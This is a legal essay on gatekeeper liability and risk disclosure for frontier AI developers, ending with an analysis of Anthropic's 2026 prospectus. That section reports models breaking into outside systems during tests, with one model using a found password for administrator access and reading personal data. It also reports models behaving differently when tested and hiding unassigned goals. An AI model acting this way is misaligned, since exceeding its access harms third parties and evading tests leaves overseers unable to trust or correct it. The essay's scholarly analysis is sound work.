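# Gatekeeper liability and mandatory risk disclosure for frontier AI developers

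## What gatekeepers do and why frontier AI raises the question

Gatekeeper liability makes a private intermediary legally responsible for a client's misconduct that it failed to stop. The idea developed in securities law, which governs the sale of shares and bonds. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing its business and its risks. It also needs an underwriter, the investment bank that buys or places the new shares, and an auditor, the accounting firm that certifies its accounts. If the document is false, investors can often sue these intermediaries as well as the company.

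Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models could harm many people who neither invest in the companies nor pay to use the models, and legal scholars have begun to ask whether disclosure and gatekeepers can help against that kind of harm too. For example, Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, asks in *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) what we can learn from the theory of financial gatekeepers about the firms that now offer to check AI systems.

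### Who knows what about a model's dangers

A developer knows how it trained a model, which dangerous abilities its staff found in testing and which safeguards failed. Customers see only the finished product, and bystanders see nothing. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes the safety practices and test procedures of frontier developers as highly opaque. Verifying safety falls largely to the companies themselves or to outside evaluators contracted to test the final product. Some of the danger may also arise before release, since a developer can use its most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators seeing any of it.

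Most of what the public learns about frontier models comes from their developers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its newest models had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and web browser. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, reports this as the company's claim. Outsiders would have had trouble learning of the ability if Anthropic had not disclosed it. Ramakrishnan thinks that society depends heavily on developers to discover and understand the risks of their own models, and that much of this dependence is unavoidable.

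### Disclosure, liability and a second signature

The law has three tools for such a gap in knowledge. The simplest is a duty to disclose. No company can publish everything it knows, so securities law limits the duty to material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would weigh in deciding whether to buy. For someone buying a house, a cracked foundation would be material, but a sticking cupboard door would not.

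A duty to disclose, on its own, encourages vague or flattering statements. Liability for false disclosure discourages them by making the company compensate anyone a false statement misled. But compensation comes only after someone has discovered the falsehood and proved it, and only if the company still has money.

The remaining tool is an intermediary who must vouch for the disclosure before the company may go ahead, and may have to pay if it was false. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 combines all three tools for public share offerings. A legislature can also use them separately, for example by requiring developers to publish risk reports that nobody has to check.

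### Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers

Reinier Kraakman, a law professor at Harvard, worked out the theory in two articles. The first, published in 1984, dealt with companies too poor to pay for the harm they do. As Kraakman (1998) later summarized it in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, the law sometimes also holds a company's managers, outside directors and accountants liable, because liability may be too low when only the company bears it. He called this a gatekeeper strategy.

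Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly profit from it but might be able to prevent it. He focused on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Holding them liable makes sense when they can detect the misconduct, can stop it by refusing, and have less to gain from it than the client does. An auditor roughly meets these conditions because it reads the company's books, the company needs its certificate, and it earns a fee while the fraudster keeps the proceeds.

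The power to refuse is the most fragile of these conditions. Kraakman wrote that when misconduct is intentional, the success of gatekeeping depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can contract around honest gatekeepers. A company refused by one adviser will look for another or do without. Langenbucher notes that gatekeeping is especially potent where the law makes the certificate mandatory. The company then cannot do without a certifier, but it can still look for one willing to approve it.

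It is doubtful that frontier AI currently meets these conditions. A third party could detect hidden dangers only with access to the model and internal test results, and with skills that are scarce outside the developers. Its refusal would stop little, because legally required audits are the exception under current AI laws, according to Langenbucher. A legislature that wanted gatekeepers would first have to give developers a reason to need them.

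### Reputational capital

Courts and scholars long thought that gatekeepers would mostly police themselves. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* calls them reputational intermediaries, professionals who stake their reputations on the information they vouch for. An auditor builds this reputational capital over many years and clients, and its certificate is worth paying for only while investors believe it. Helping one client cheat would risk that reputation for a single fee.

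The argument comes down to an inequality. Let *F* be what a gatekeeper gains by going along with a client's fraud, *R* the value of its reputation across all its clients, and *p* the chance that the market discovers the failure and blames the gatekeeper for it. Going along is a bad bargain as long as

*p* × *R* > *F*.

Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, should have been safe by this reasoning. According to remarks by Columbia law professor John Coffee, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Andersen had 2,300 audit clients and $9 billion in revenue, about $100 million of it from Enron. Even if Andersen's reputation was worth only one year's revenue, going along with Enron would have been profitable only if the chance of exposure was below about 1.1 percent. Yet Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, and Andersen did not survive it. Coffee treats the case as the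 model example of gatekeeper failure, though he warns that Enron was too unusual to prove by itself that the whole system had failed.

One explanation is that an individual partner makes the decision, and a partner whose career rests on one large client faces a very different *F* and *R* from the partnership as a whole. Langenbucher collects this and other objections from the literature. A single client's fees can be worth more than the gatekeeper's wider reputation. Market participants often cannot tell that a gatekeeper has failed, which makes *p* small. Reputation also loses value in a boom, when investors are less likely to ask who checked the accounts. A firm or partner nearing the end of its working life has little future business to protect.

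Consulting work makes the conflict worse, because an auditor that also sells advice to a client risks losing both contracts by refusing to sign. Philip Laskawy, a former global chairman of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, conceded in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms* that consulting fees of many millions may look like a conflict of interest, but said partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee because their firm's reputation mattered too much. His argument relies on the reputational theory, and Enron is evidence against it. Congress was not persuaded, and in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 it barred auditors from selling various consulting services to the companies they audit.

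All three terms of the inequality look worse for AI. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so any one of them could provide a large part of a specialist checker's income. Many checkers are new firms that, as Langenbucher observes, have not yet built the reputation of established auditors. If the danger is a rare catastrophe, a careless examination will look the same as a careful one for years.

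Liability can make up some of the shortfall by adding damages to what the gatekeeper stands to lose. Scholars disagree about how strict it should be, and it has side effects. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, points out that gatekeepers may work harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, for instance by deliberately overlooking problems. He adds that when several gatekeepers serve the same transaction, there can be gaps between their areas of responsibility.

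### Harm to investors and harm to the public

Securities law was built around investors who paid too much for a share because the company hid something. Most proposals for AI are meant to protect other people, who may have no dealings with the developer.

A fact can matter a great deal to the public and little to investors, or the reverse. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model would substantially help someone build a biological weapon. The public cares because people might die, while investors, as investors, care to the extent that the finding threatens earnings through lawsuits, lost customers or a ban. If nobody could trace an attack to the model, the share price might hardly move. Conversely, the loss of a large corporate customer is plainly material to shareholders but irrelevant to anyone worried about weapons. A disclosure regime written for investors will therefore reveal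 dangers to the public mainly when the company expects those dangers to hurt its earnings.

The two kinds of harm also differ in who pays the compensation. When a company compensates shareholders whom its managers deceived, the money ultimately comes from its other shareholders. Jennifer Arlen and William Carney argued in 1992, as Kraakman recounts, that unless such liability leads managers to monitor one another, it merely moves assets from one group of innocent investors to another. When a company compensates an injured outsider, its owners pay for damage their business did to somebody else, so the economic case for liability is stronger here than in securities law, where the model originated. The legal route is harder, however, because an injured outsider has usually read no disclosure and bought nothing because of it. A right to sue over false statements, copied unchanged from securities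 law, would therefore be of little use to her.

### What a victim can already claim from the developer

Tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them, applies to frontier developers without any new statute. Its usual standard is negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, as when a driver hits a cyclist while reading a text message. Courts consider industry practice when deciding what care is reasonable, but they can find a common practice negligent. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

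Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. A tiger's owner must pay if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, even if the cage was sound. American courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says frontier AI development might conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to lengthen the list.

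Van der Merwe and colleagues work through three hypothetical cases under the negligence standard. In the first, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from a poorly secured test environment and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the third, a company releases a model without proper testing or safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm he could not have built otherwise. They think it plausible that the developer is liable in all three. Liability is least certain in the third case, since courts may treat an unforeseeable misuse as breaking the chain of responsibility, and some have shielded gun manufacturers even where misuse was foreseeable.

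Courts have only begun to hear cases over these models. Ramakrishnan describes a first major batch of suits, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in Florida and *Raine v. OpenAI* in California, and new statutes. The statutes respond mostly to the kinds of harm alleged in those suits, such as suicides that chatbots are said to have encouraged.

Even a well-run tort system would leave significant gaps. A person whose bank password was stolen may never find out that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. Lawsuits can take years, and most viable claims settle before a court clarifies the law. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns. A developer worth 100 billion dollars would lose the same amount in an accident that costs 100 billion as in one that costs 500 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one.

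One response is to make the developer's own liability stricter. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would do this for disasters above certain thresholds, including 100 deaths or a billion dollars in property damage. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Stricter liability would ease this problem of proof, but it would not give the developer more money to pay damages.

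Ramakrishnan expects the threat of tort suits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because what they find can be used as evidence against them. Kraakman summarizes a similar point from Arlen's 1994 work on corporate crime, that a company may monitor too little, or not at all, if its own findings can make it liable. This is a serious weakness of liability for frontier AI, where the developer is often the only party able to investigate these risks. Ramakrishnan favours negligence as the main basis of tort liability for AI, but he concludes that liability after the fact is not enough, and that government bodies or credibly neutral outside experts must have the power to check that developers investigate their risks properly.

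The case for a second responsible party starts from these shortcomings. Kraakman argued in 1984 that another defendant adds assets when the company's own run out. That argument carries less weight here than in most industries, because a small testing firm owns far less than the developer it examines. A large auditor or insurer would add more, but hardly enough to cover a catastrophe. The better argument is about information. An outsider that has access to the model and could lose its own money by vouching for a false report has a reason to look for dangers the developer would rather not find.

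Tuch regards gatekeeper liability as a supplement to the direct liability of companies and individuals, justified only if the combination deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. He considers that very hard to establish even in finance, where gatekeepers have worked for decades.

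## How the Securities Act of 1933 makes underwriters and auditors answer for disclosure

The Securities Act of 1933 lists the people who can be held liable for a false registration statement and requires most of them to prove they were careful. Courts have had to decide how much checking is enough.

### From filing to lawsuit

An offering begins when the company, which the law calls the issuer, files a registration statement with the SEC. Section 6 of the Act, reprinted in McGraw Hill's *Selected Sections of Securities Act of 1933*, requires the chief executive, the chief financial and accounting officers and a majority of the board to sign it. The Act lists thirty-two items the statement must contain, and the SEC has added one regulation for the financial statements and another for everything else. In *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a federal judge in New York explains that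 the issuer must also include any other material information needed to keep the required statements from being misleading (Cote, 2004). The prospectus is the part of the filing that goes to buyers.

The SEC's staff then reads the filing and asks for changes. While the staff was reviewing Anthropic's filing, SEC chair Paul Atkins said in an interview covered in Asianet Newsable's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Says SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic's 'Unusual' AI* that the staff asks questions to draw out fuller disclosure. The SEC does not certify that the filing is true, and the Act forbids sellers from suggesting otherwise.

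During this waiting period the underwriters may look for buyers, but they may not complete a sale until the registration statement takes effect. In any later lawsuit, the court asks whether the statement was true on that date and what each defendant then had reason to believe.

In a typical large offering, the underwriters buy the shares from the issuer at a discount and resell them to the public at a fixed price. Buyers who later find a falsehood must sue within one year of when they discovered it or should have discovered it, and no more than three years after the public offering. If an issuer has buyers sign away their rights, the Act makes the waiver void.

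### Who is liable and what each must prove

Section 11 lets anyone who acquired the security sue, unless the defendants prove that the buyer knew of the falsehood. Under *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code, the buyer must show that the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact that it needed. The buyer does not have to show that anyone lied, and usually does not have to show reliance on the statement. People who bought after the issuer had published a further twelve months of earnings must prove reliance, but they can do so without having read the statement.

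The defendants' positions differ as follows:

| Defendant | Liable for | Defence for parts no expert certified | Defence for parts an expert certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The whole statement | No due diligence defence | No due diligence defence |
| Signing officers, directors, underwriters | The whole statement | Investigated reasonably, and reasonably believed it true | Had no reasonable ground to think it untrue, and did not think so |
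| Auditor or other named expert | Only the part it certified | Not liable | Investigated reasonably, and reasonably believed it true |

The issuer is strictly liable. It can argue that the error was immaterial or that something else caused the loss, but taking care is not a defense. For other defendants, the standard of reasonableness is that of a "prudent man in the management of his own property".

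Under Section 11, an expert is someone whose profession gives authority to a statement, such as an accountant, engineer or appraiser. Experts become liable only if they agree to be named as having prepared or certified material for the registration statement. The issuer must file that consent in writing, so an expert can avoid Section 11 liability by refusing, as rating agencies later did. Once an auditor has certified the annual accounts and consented to be named, the underwriters no longer have to investigate those accounts themselves, though they still need a reasonable basis for trusting them.

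The Act also lets a director or underwriter who loses confidence in an offering escape liability before the registration statement takes effect. They must resign or refuse to act, and tell both the issuer and the SEC in writing that they have done so and will not be responsible for the statement. Because the SEC is told, it is harder for the issuer to quietly replace an honest gatekeeper, which was the danger Kraakman pointed out.

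Liability is joint and several, so a buyer can collect the full amount from any one defendant, who must then recover the others' shares from them. Outside directors, who are not part of the company's management, are treated more leniently unless they knew of the falsehood. Section 12(a)(2) lets a buyer return the security to whoever sold it using a false prospectus and get back the price, unless the seller proves that reasonable care would not have revealed the error.

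### Escott v. BarChris

For thirty-five years after the Act passed, courts gave defendants almost no guidance on what counted as a reasonable investigation. McLean (1968), a federal trial judge in New York, gave the first full answer in *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.*

BarChris built bowling alleys. Automatic pin-setting machines had made bowling fashionable, and the company's sales rose from about $800,000 in 1956 to over $9 million in 1960. But it was always short of cash, because customers made a small down payment and gave notes for the rest, payable over several years. BarChris sold these notes to a finance company called Talcott, and might have to buy them back if the customers stopped paying. In May 1961 it sold debentures, a kind of bond, to the public. By then the industry had built too many alleys. The bondholders sued in October 1962, and BarChris filed for bankruptcy four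 days later.

The prospectus put the company's unfilled orders at $6.9 million, when the correct figure was $2.4 million. It also reported almost twice the true gross profit for the first quarter of 1961. Officers had lent the company money that it had not repaid, and they intended to spend more than $1 million of the proceeds in ways the prospectus did not mention, mostly on old debts. McLean ruled that all of this was material. But he found it immaterial that the prospectus overstated 1960 earnings by some 15 percent, giving them as 75 cents a share instead of 65. The bonds were speculative, their buyers wanted growth, and the true earnings were still about double those of 1959, so he doubted that the correct number would have put anyone off.

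Every officer and director who had signed pleaded due diligence, and none escaped liability entirely. The two founders had little schooling and may not have understood the prospectus, but McLean held that a director is liable whether or not he has read what he signs. Auslander, the chairman of a Long Island bank, had joined the board a month before the offering, after BarChris's president promised to deposit $1 million in his bank. He first signed a loose signature page without knowing what it belonged to, and later relied on the officers' word that the prospectus was correct. McLean held him liable for everything except the audited 1960 accounts, reasoning that a prudent man would not act in an important matter on the word of people he barely knew.

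The lead underwriter, Drexel, had done more. Its partner and its lawyers asked sensible questions, including whether the figure for unfilled orders was firm and whether BarChris might have to take alleys back from defaulting customers. The treasurer's answers satisfied them. A junior lawyer then spent one day at BarChris's office, where the only major contract he could remember seeing was an insurance policy. Nobody on Drexel's side looked at the customer contracts behind the order figure or read the agreements with Talcott. The company had not written up minutes for several executive committee meetings, and the lawyers accepted the explanation that the business had been routine. The treasurer's notes showed that the committee had discussed customers' defaults and learned that the company was building or about to build twelve alleys for which it had no contracts.

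Drexel argued that directors may trust a company's officers, so underwriters should be able to do the same. McLean disagreed, because officers who want an underwriter's money have a motive to exaggerate. If underwriters could simply accept management's answers, he wrote, making them liable would give investors no additional protection. Underwriters had to make some reasonable attempt to verify what management told them. The seven other investment banks had investigated nothing and relied on Drexel, so they were bound by its failure too.

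The auditor, Peat, Marwick, gave most of the work to an accountant of about thirty who was not yet certified and had never dealt with the bowling industry. He recorded an alley as sold although BarChris still operated it, because he did not know that Heavenly Lanes and Capitol Lanes were the same place. In May 1961 he spent 20½ hours checking for later changes in the company's finances and found none of the problems. Judge McLean applied the accounting profession's own standards and found that the accountant had skipped steps in his firm's written programme. But McLean excused him for errors that nothing in the records would have revealed, such as a bank balance that an officer had temporarily inflated through a secret arrangement.

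McLean set a fairly modest standard. He expected lawyers and bankers to check easily verifiable facts against the original records, but not to conduct an audit, and he declined to lay down a rule for every case. His approach works where an outsider can check a claim against a document, as Drexel's lawyers could have done by comparing the figure for unfilled orders with the contracts. It gives gatekeepers much less guidance where a company keeps no such records.

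### The WorldCom underwriters

In BarChris, the underwriters could rely on the auditor for the 1960 accounts. The 2002 collapse of the telecommunications company WorldCom tested the limits of that reliance, because its audited accounts were in doubt.

WorldCom's largest expense was its line costs, the charges it paid for carrying calls and data over networks. From April 2001 its managers recorded part of these costs as capital investment, which made current profits look higher. They moved $771 million this way for the first quarter alone. WorldCom eventually corrected its accounts by about $76 billion, turning net assets of roughly $50 billion into a deficit of $20 billion. Its investors included the buyers of two bond issues, $5 billion in May 2000 and $11.9 billion in May 2001. The second was then the largest public debt offering in American history.

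According to Cote, the banks' enquiries for the 2001 issue consisted of sending written questions, holding telephone calls with the company (Andersen joined one), and reading board minutes, a credit agreement, public filings and press releases. Scott Sullivan, the company's finance chief and a participant in the fraud, answered most of the questions. J.P. Morgan, one of the two lead banks, warned its bankers in an internal handbook that they could not take an issuer's representations at face value.

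The banks had reasons to be suspicious. Before the 2000 bond issue, Andersen had stated that it knew of no material changes needed to bring the unaudited quarterly figures into line with generally accepted accounting principles. It omitted that assurance from its letters for the 2001 issue. A J.P. Morgan banker noticed, but a colleague at the other lead bank, Salomon Smith Barney, advised against being too vocal because WorldCom was difficult about the subject. Several banks had lowered their own credit ratings for WorldCom in February 2001. While helping to sell the bonds, J.P. Morgan bought $150 million of protection against a WorldCom default and took care that its client did not find out.

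WorldCom could pressure its gatekeepers because they wanted its business. Before the 2000 issue, a Salomon banker had drafted a detailed risk factors section, and the banks removed it at WorldCom's request. WorldCom promised a leading role in the 2001 issue to any bank that committed at least $800 million to its new credit line. Bank of America estimated that this role would earn it 20 to 25 percent of a fee of $10 million to $12.5 million, or roughly $2 million to $3 million.

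The banks argued that they were entitled to rely on the audited accounts. Cote accepted this in principle, but she held that reliance on audited statements "may not be blind" where red flags appear, as the law firm Proskauer (2005) told its clients. WorldCom had reported much lower line costs relative to revenue than its competitors did, and she left it to a jury to decide whether that should have alerted the banks. The quarterly figures were unaudited, and a comfort letter from Andersen did not turn them into an expert's certified statement, so the banks had to show that they had conducted a reasonable investigation of their own.

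Cote refused most of the banks' request to end the case before trial, but she did not find that they had been careless, and no jury ever decided whether they had been. Citigroup, which owned Salomon, had already agreed to pay $2.575 billion. *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossman, describes this as the largest payment by a third party in a securities class action. The remaining banks settled in early 2005.

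A better investigation might have exposed the fraud. The plaintiffs pointed to an internal report from April 2001 that put first-quarter capital spending at $1.69 billion, $544 million less than the figure WorldCom published a few days later. A banker who compared the two would have had an obvious reason to ask about the difference. When the company's internal auditors pursued a similar discrepancy in 2002, one of them found the transfers within hours. But the managers had concealed the scheme from Andersen, and might well have kept the report from the banks too.

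The WorldCom case suggests that liability alone may not make gatekeepers careful. The banks risked billions of dollars in liability for modest fees, yet did little due diligence. This may be partly because they thought a default unlikely and each had lending and advisory business with WorldCom to protect. They also had little time, because WorldCom used shelf registration, which lets an issuer register securities in advance and sell them in batches when the market is favourable. The lawyers' record of due diligence for the 2000 issue covers nine days.

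That problem could become more common. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies use shelf registration almost as soon as they go public, without the current twelve-month wait, according to the National Law Review's *Proposed Registered Offering Reform*. The law firm A&O Shearman expects final rules on some of the agency's wider reforms in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026). Gatekeepers have meanwhile learned to document their work. An article in Business Law Today treats underwriters' standard processes as essential evidence that their judgment was reasonable. These processes can improve an investigation, but they can also produce records that serve the underwriters' legal defence, which is the kind of effort Tuch warns about.

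### How much the buyers can recover

Section 11 measures damages by a formula. For a buyer who still holds the share when she sues, it is

damages per share = min(*price paid*, *offering price*) − *value at suit*.

Suppose an issuer sells 100 million shares at $50, and the price has fallen to $30 when the buyers sue. If they all paid at least $50 and kept their shares, the starting claim is $20 per share, or $2 billion in total. The U.S. Code uses the share's value at the time of suit, not its market price, so this calculation assumes that the two are equal. A party can dispute that assumption by arguing that the market was in a panic or still deceived.

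A buyer who sold the share at $40 before the suit can claim $10. One who sells at $35 after suing but before judgment can claim $15. If she sells at $25 instead, her claim stays at $20, because a sale after the suit can reduce damages but not increase them. Someone who paid $60 on the stock exchange can also claim only $20, because the formula excludes anything paid above the offering price.

The defendants may then prove that part of the fall had other causes. If they show that $12 of the $20 came from a general fall in share prices, $8 remains and the claim shrinks to $800 million. They bear the burden of proof, which can be heavy. The defendants in BarChris blamed the bondholders' entire loss on the decline of bowling. McLean called this extreme and postponed the question until he could consider each buyer's claim.

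The Act also caps an underwriter's liability at the total offering price of the securities it underwrote and sold to the public, unless it knowingly received a benefit from the issuer for its work that the other underwriters did not share proportionately. An underwriter that sold 5 million of the 100 million shares would therefore owe at most 5 million × $50 = $250 million. Without the cap, joint and several liability could make it pay the whole $800 million if the others were insolvent. In this example, the cap helps only underwriters that sold fewer than 16 million shares, because 16 million × $50 is $800 million.

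An auditor has no such cap, but it is liable only for what it certified. Suppose that errors in the audited accounts caused $3 of the remaining $8, and false statements elsewhere in the prospectus caused $5. If the auditor can prove this division, it faces $300 million. If it cannot, it may owe the full $800 million, even if its fee was a tiny fraction of that.

All these figures depend on a market price. A court doesn't have to estimate how badly the falsehood hurt the buyer, because the formula starts from what she paid and what she has left. A court would have no comparable numbers for a person injured by an AI system, so a legislature would have to write a different measure of damages.

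### Where Section 11 stops

In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held unanimously that buyers can sue under Section 11 only if they can trace their shares to the registration statement they say is false. Slack had listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in 2019 without selling new ones or using an underwriter. About 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones became available for sale at the same time. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares but could not show which kind he had, so his Section 11 claim failed before any court had decided whether the statement was false.

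Tracing is easier in an ordinary first offering, because existing shareholders usually promise not to sell for several months. Until that period ends, every share on the market comes from the offering. Afterwards, existing shareholders' shares mix with those from the offering, and later buyers can rarely prove which they hold. The $2 billion claim in the example assumes that every holder can. Slack's method of listing also had no underwriter. A law that attaches liability to an intermediary's role works poorly if companies can reach the market without that intermediary.

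A statement of opinion in a registration statement can also be misleading. Omnicare, a pharmacy company serving nursing homes, had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the issuer leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. A reasonable investor who reads that a company believes its conduct is lawful expects the belief to have some basis, and would be misled if the company had never consulted a lawyer or knew that the government took the opposite view.

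Much of what a frontier developer could tell the public about its models would be opinion in this sense, such as its belief that its safeguards are adequate. After *Omnicare*, the developer avoids liability for such a statement only if it sincerely holds the opinion and is not hiding test results that contradict what a reader would assume from it. This rule is useful for risk disclosure, but an outsider can't invoke it without knowing what the tests found.

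Forecasts receive less protection in an initial public offering than they do later. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for companies already filing reports with the SEC, which protects predictions accompanied by meaningful warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. Companies going public must rely on an older court doctrine, under which specific warnings near a prediction can make it immaterial. Atkins has been looking for ways to reduce shareholder suits more generally. *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (Corso, 2026) reports that he suggested protecting public companies that fail to report how a highly publicized event affected their business.

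Outside registered offerings, investors usually have to sue for fraud under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 10(b) covers false statements made long after a company has gone public, but it requires proof that the defendant intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless, so an auditor that was merely careless is not liable. Private plaintiffs must also show that the defendant itself committed the fraud. Two Supreme Court decisions made this hard to prove against gatekeepers, and a third later made it somewhat easier.

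In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), a bank was the trustee for holders of bonds that financed a property development in Colorado. It had reason to doubt the valuation of the land securing the bonds, yet agreed to postpone an independent review until after a new issue went on sale. The issuer defaulted. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that private investors cannot sue someone for aiding another's fraud. The following year, Congress gave the SEC, but not investors, the power to pursue those who aid fraud.

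*Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) concerned a firm that managed a family of mutual funds and had allegedly helped write their misleading prospectuses. The Court held, again by five to four, that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it. The funds were legally separate from the firm, so the prospectuses were the funds' own statements, much as a speech belongs to the politician who delivers it rather than the speechwriter. An adviser can therefore draft a false statement without being liable to investors for making it.

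*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) narrowed that gap. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, sent emails telling prospective investors that a client had $10 million in confirmed assets, although he knew the client had reported assets of less than $400,000. His boss had supplied the wording, so under *Janus* the statement was not Lorenzo's. The Court still upheld his liability, because someone who knowingly spreads another person's lie takes part in a scheme to defraud. Liability on this basis requires intent, so the decision would not have helped BarChris's bondholders against Drexel, whose lawyers had believed what the treasurer told them.

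## What securities law already covers when a frontier developer sells shares

Anthropic's main business is training and selling frontier models, and its initial public offering in November 2026 was subject to the Securities Act. Its prospectus describes dangers of those models at length. If one of these descriptions was false and material when the registration statement took effect, buyers of the shares can sue under Section 11. The Act therefore already regulates some of what a developer tells the public about safety.

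### The Anthropic and SpaceX offerings

Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which gave it the option to go public once the SEC finished its review. An issuer may keep such drafts private for months. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), the issuer must publish the registration statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, after five confidential amendments. It amended the filing again on 2 November, and the SEC declared it effective on 18 November.

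In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) reported that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion, and the selling shareholders received the rest. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the 22 underwriters. The group also included J.P. Morgan, Citigroup and Bank of America, which had all competed for WorldCom's business about 25 years earlier.

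Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement. Anthropic did not register those shares, so these buyers have no Section 11 claim. Unlike ordinary buyers, they are large enough to demand answers from Anthropic before investing.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 20 May, and its shares began trading on 12 June. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had already produced large numbers of sexualized images of real people, including children. Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus in April, and CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) carries its report. SpaceX told investors that agencies around the world were investigating the images, and that the investigations could lead to lawsuits, liability and the loss of access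 to some markets, as had happened before.

SpaceX's warning is about the harm the images could do to SpaceX, and it mentions the women and children in them only as the source of a legal problem. This is what the law requires, since a prospectus exists to help investors value a share. Anthropic writes more about harm to other people, but it too must connect that harm to its business. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand, finances and operating results.

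Anthropic's risk factors section is also 93 pages long, far more than the 15 pages above which the SEC asks companies to include a summary. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the whole filing at 335 pages, so risk factors take up about 28 percent of it.

### Which safety statements are easiest to sue over

A buyer who sues under Section 11 over Anthropic's safety statements has the best chance with statements about past events, because evidence can show that they are wrong.

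Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports several such statements. Anthropic wrote that four of its models had entered outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An outside testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. One model, an early version, had been given an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to a third party's system, collected more credentials, changed settings and read an individual's personal data.

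If the logs showed that six models had broken out, or that one had stolen thousands of people's records, the prospectus would contain an untrue statement of fact. Anthropic could not defend itself by showing that it had investigated carefully, because the issuer's liability is strict. The buyer would still have to prove the difference was material. A court might doubt that two more models would matter to someone valuing a company at $1.5 trillion, but it would probably take the stolen records more seriously.

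Descriptions of tests and safeguards are also statements of fact, though they leave more room for argument. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it has strict guardrails and special access programmes designed to block misuse, and that its checks on customers vary with how they reach its models. A lawyer for the underwriters could verify that the programmes exist and read the rules for admitting customers, but would find it harder to say what would make the word "strict" false. An engineer might call a guardrail strict if it stops 95 percent of dangerous requests, while someone worried about the remaining 5 percent might call it useless.

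Opinions are safer for the issuer than statements of fact. Anthropic said it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may judge wrongly. Under *Omnicare*, a buyer would need evidence that Anthropic was insincere or hid facts that undercut its judgement, such as an internal memo in which the safety staff opposed a release. One dissenting employee probably would not be enough, because reasonable investors know that experts disagree.

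Some sentences mix fact and opinion. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence that the models deliberately tried to escape human oversight during the test incidents or coordinated with one another. Literally, this reports only what a search found, but a reader will assume that the search was done properly. If Anthropic had examined only a few of the transcripts, the sentence could mislead even though it was true. Anthropic gave readers another reason for caution by acknowledging, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* (2026), that some models change their behaviour when they detect a test, and that its most capable ones have become better at hiding goals they were not assigned.

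Forecasts are hardest to challenge when specific warnings accompany them, even in an initial offering. Anthropic told investors not to expect its revenue to keep growing at recent rates. It also warned that it might halt parts of its development again if its security fell behind the abilities of its models. If it does, a buyer who loses money would struggle to claim that the company hadn't disclosed the risk.

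A forecast can still rest on a factual claim. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company in effect suggested a $40 trillion market by estimating the economic value that knowledge workers produced worldwide in 2025. A buyer could not sue merely because Anthropic captured little of that market, but she might have a claim if the company had invented the wage data behind the estimate.

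### Risks that have already happened

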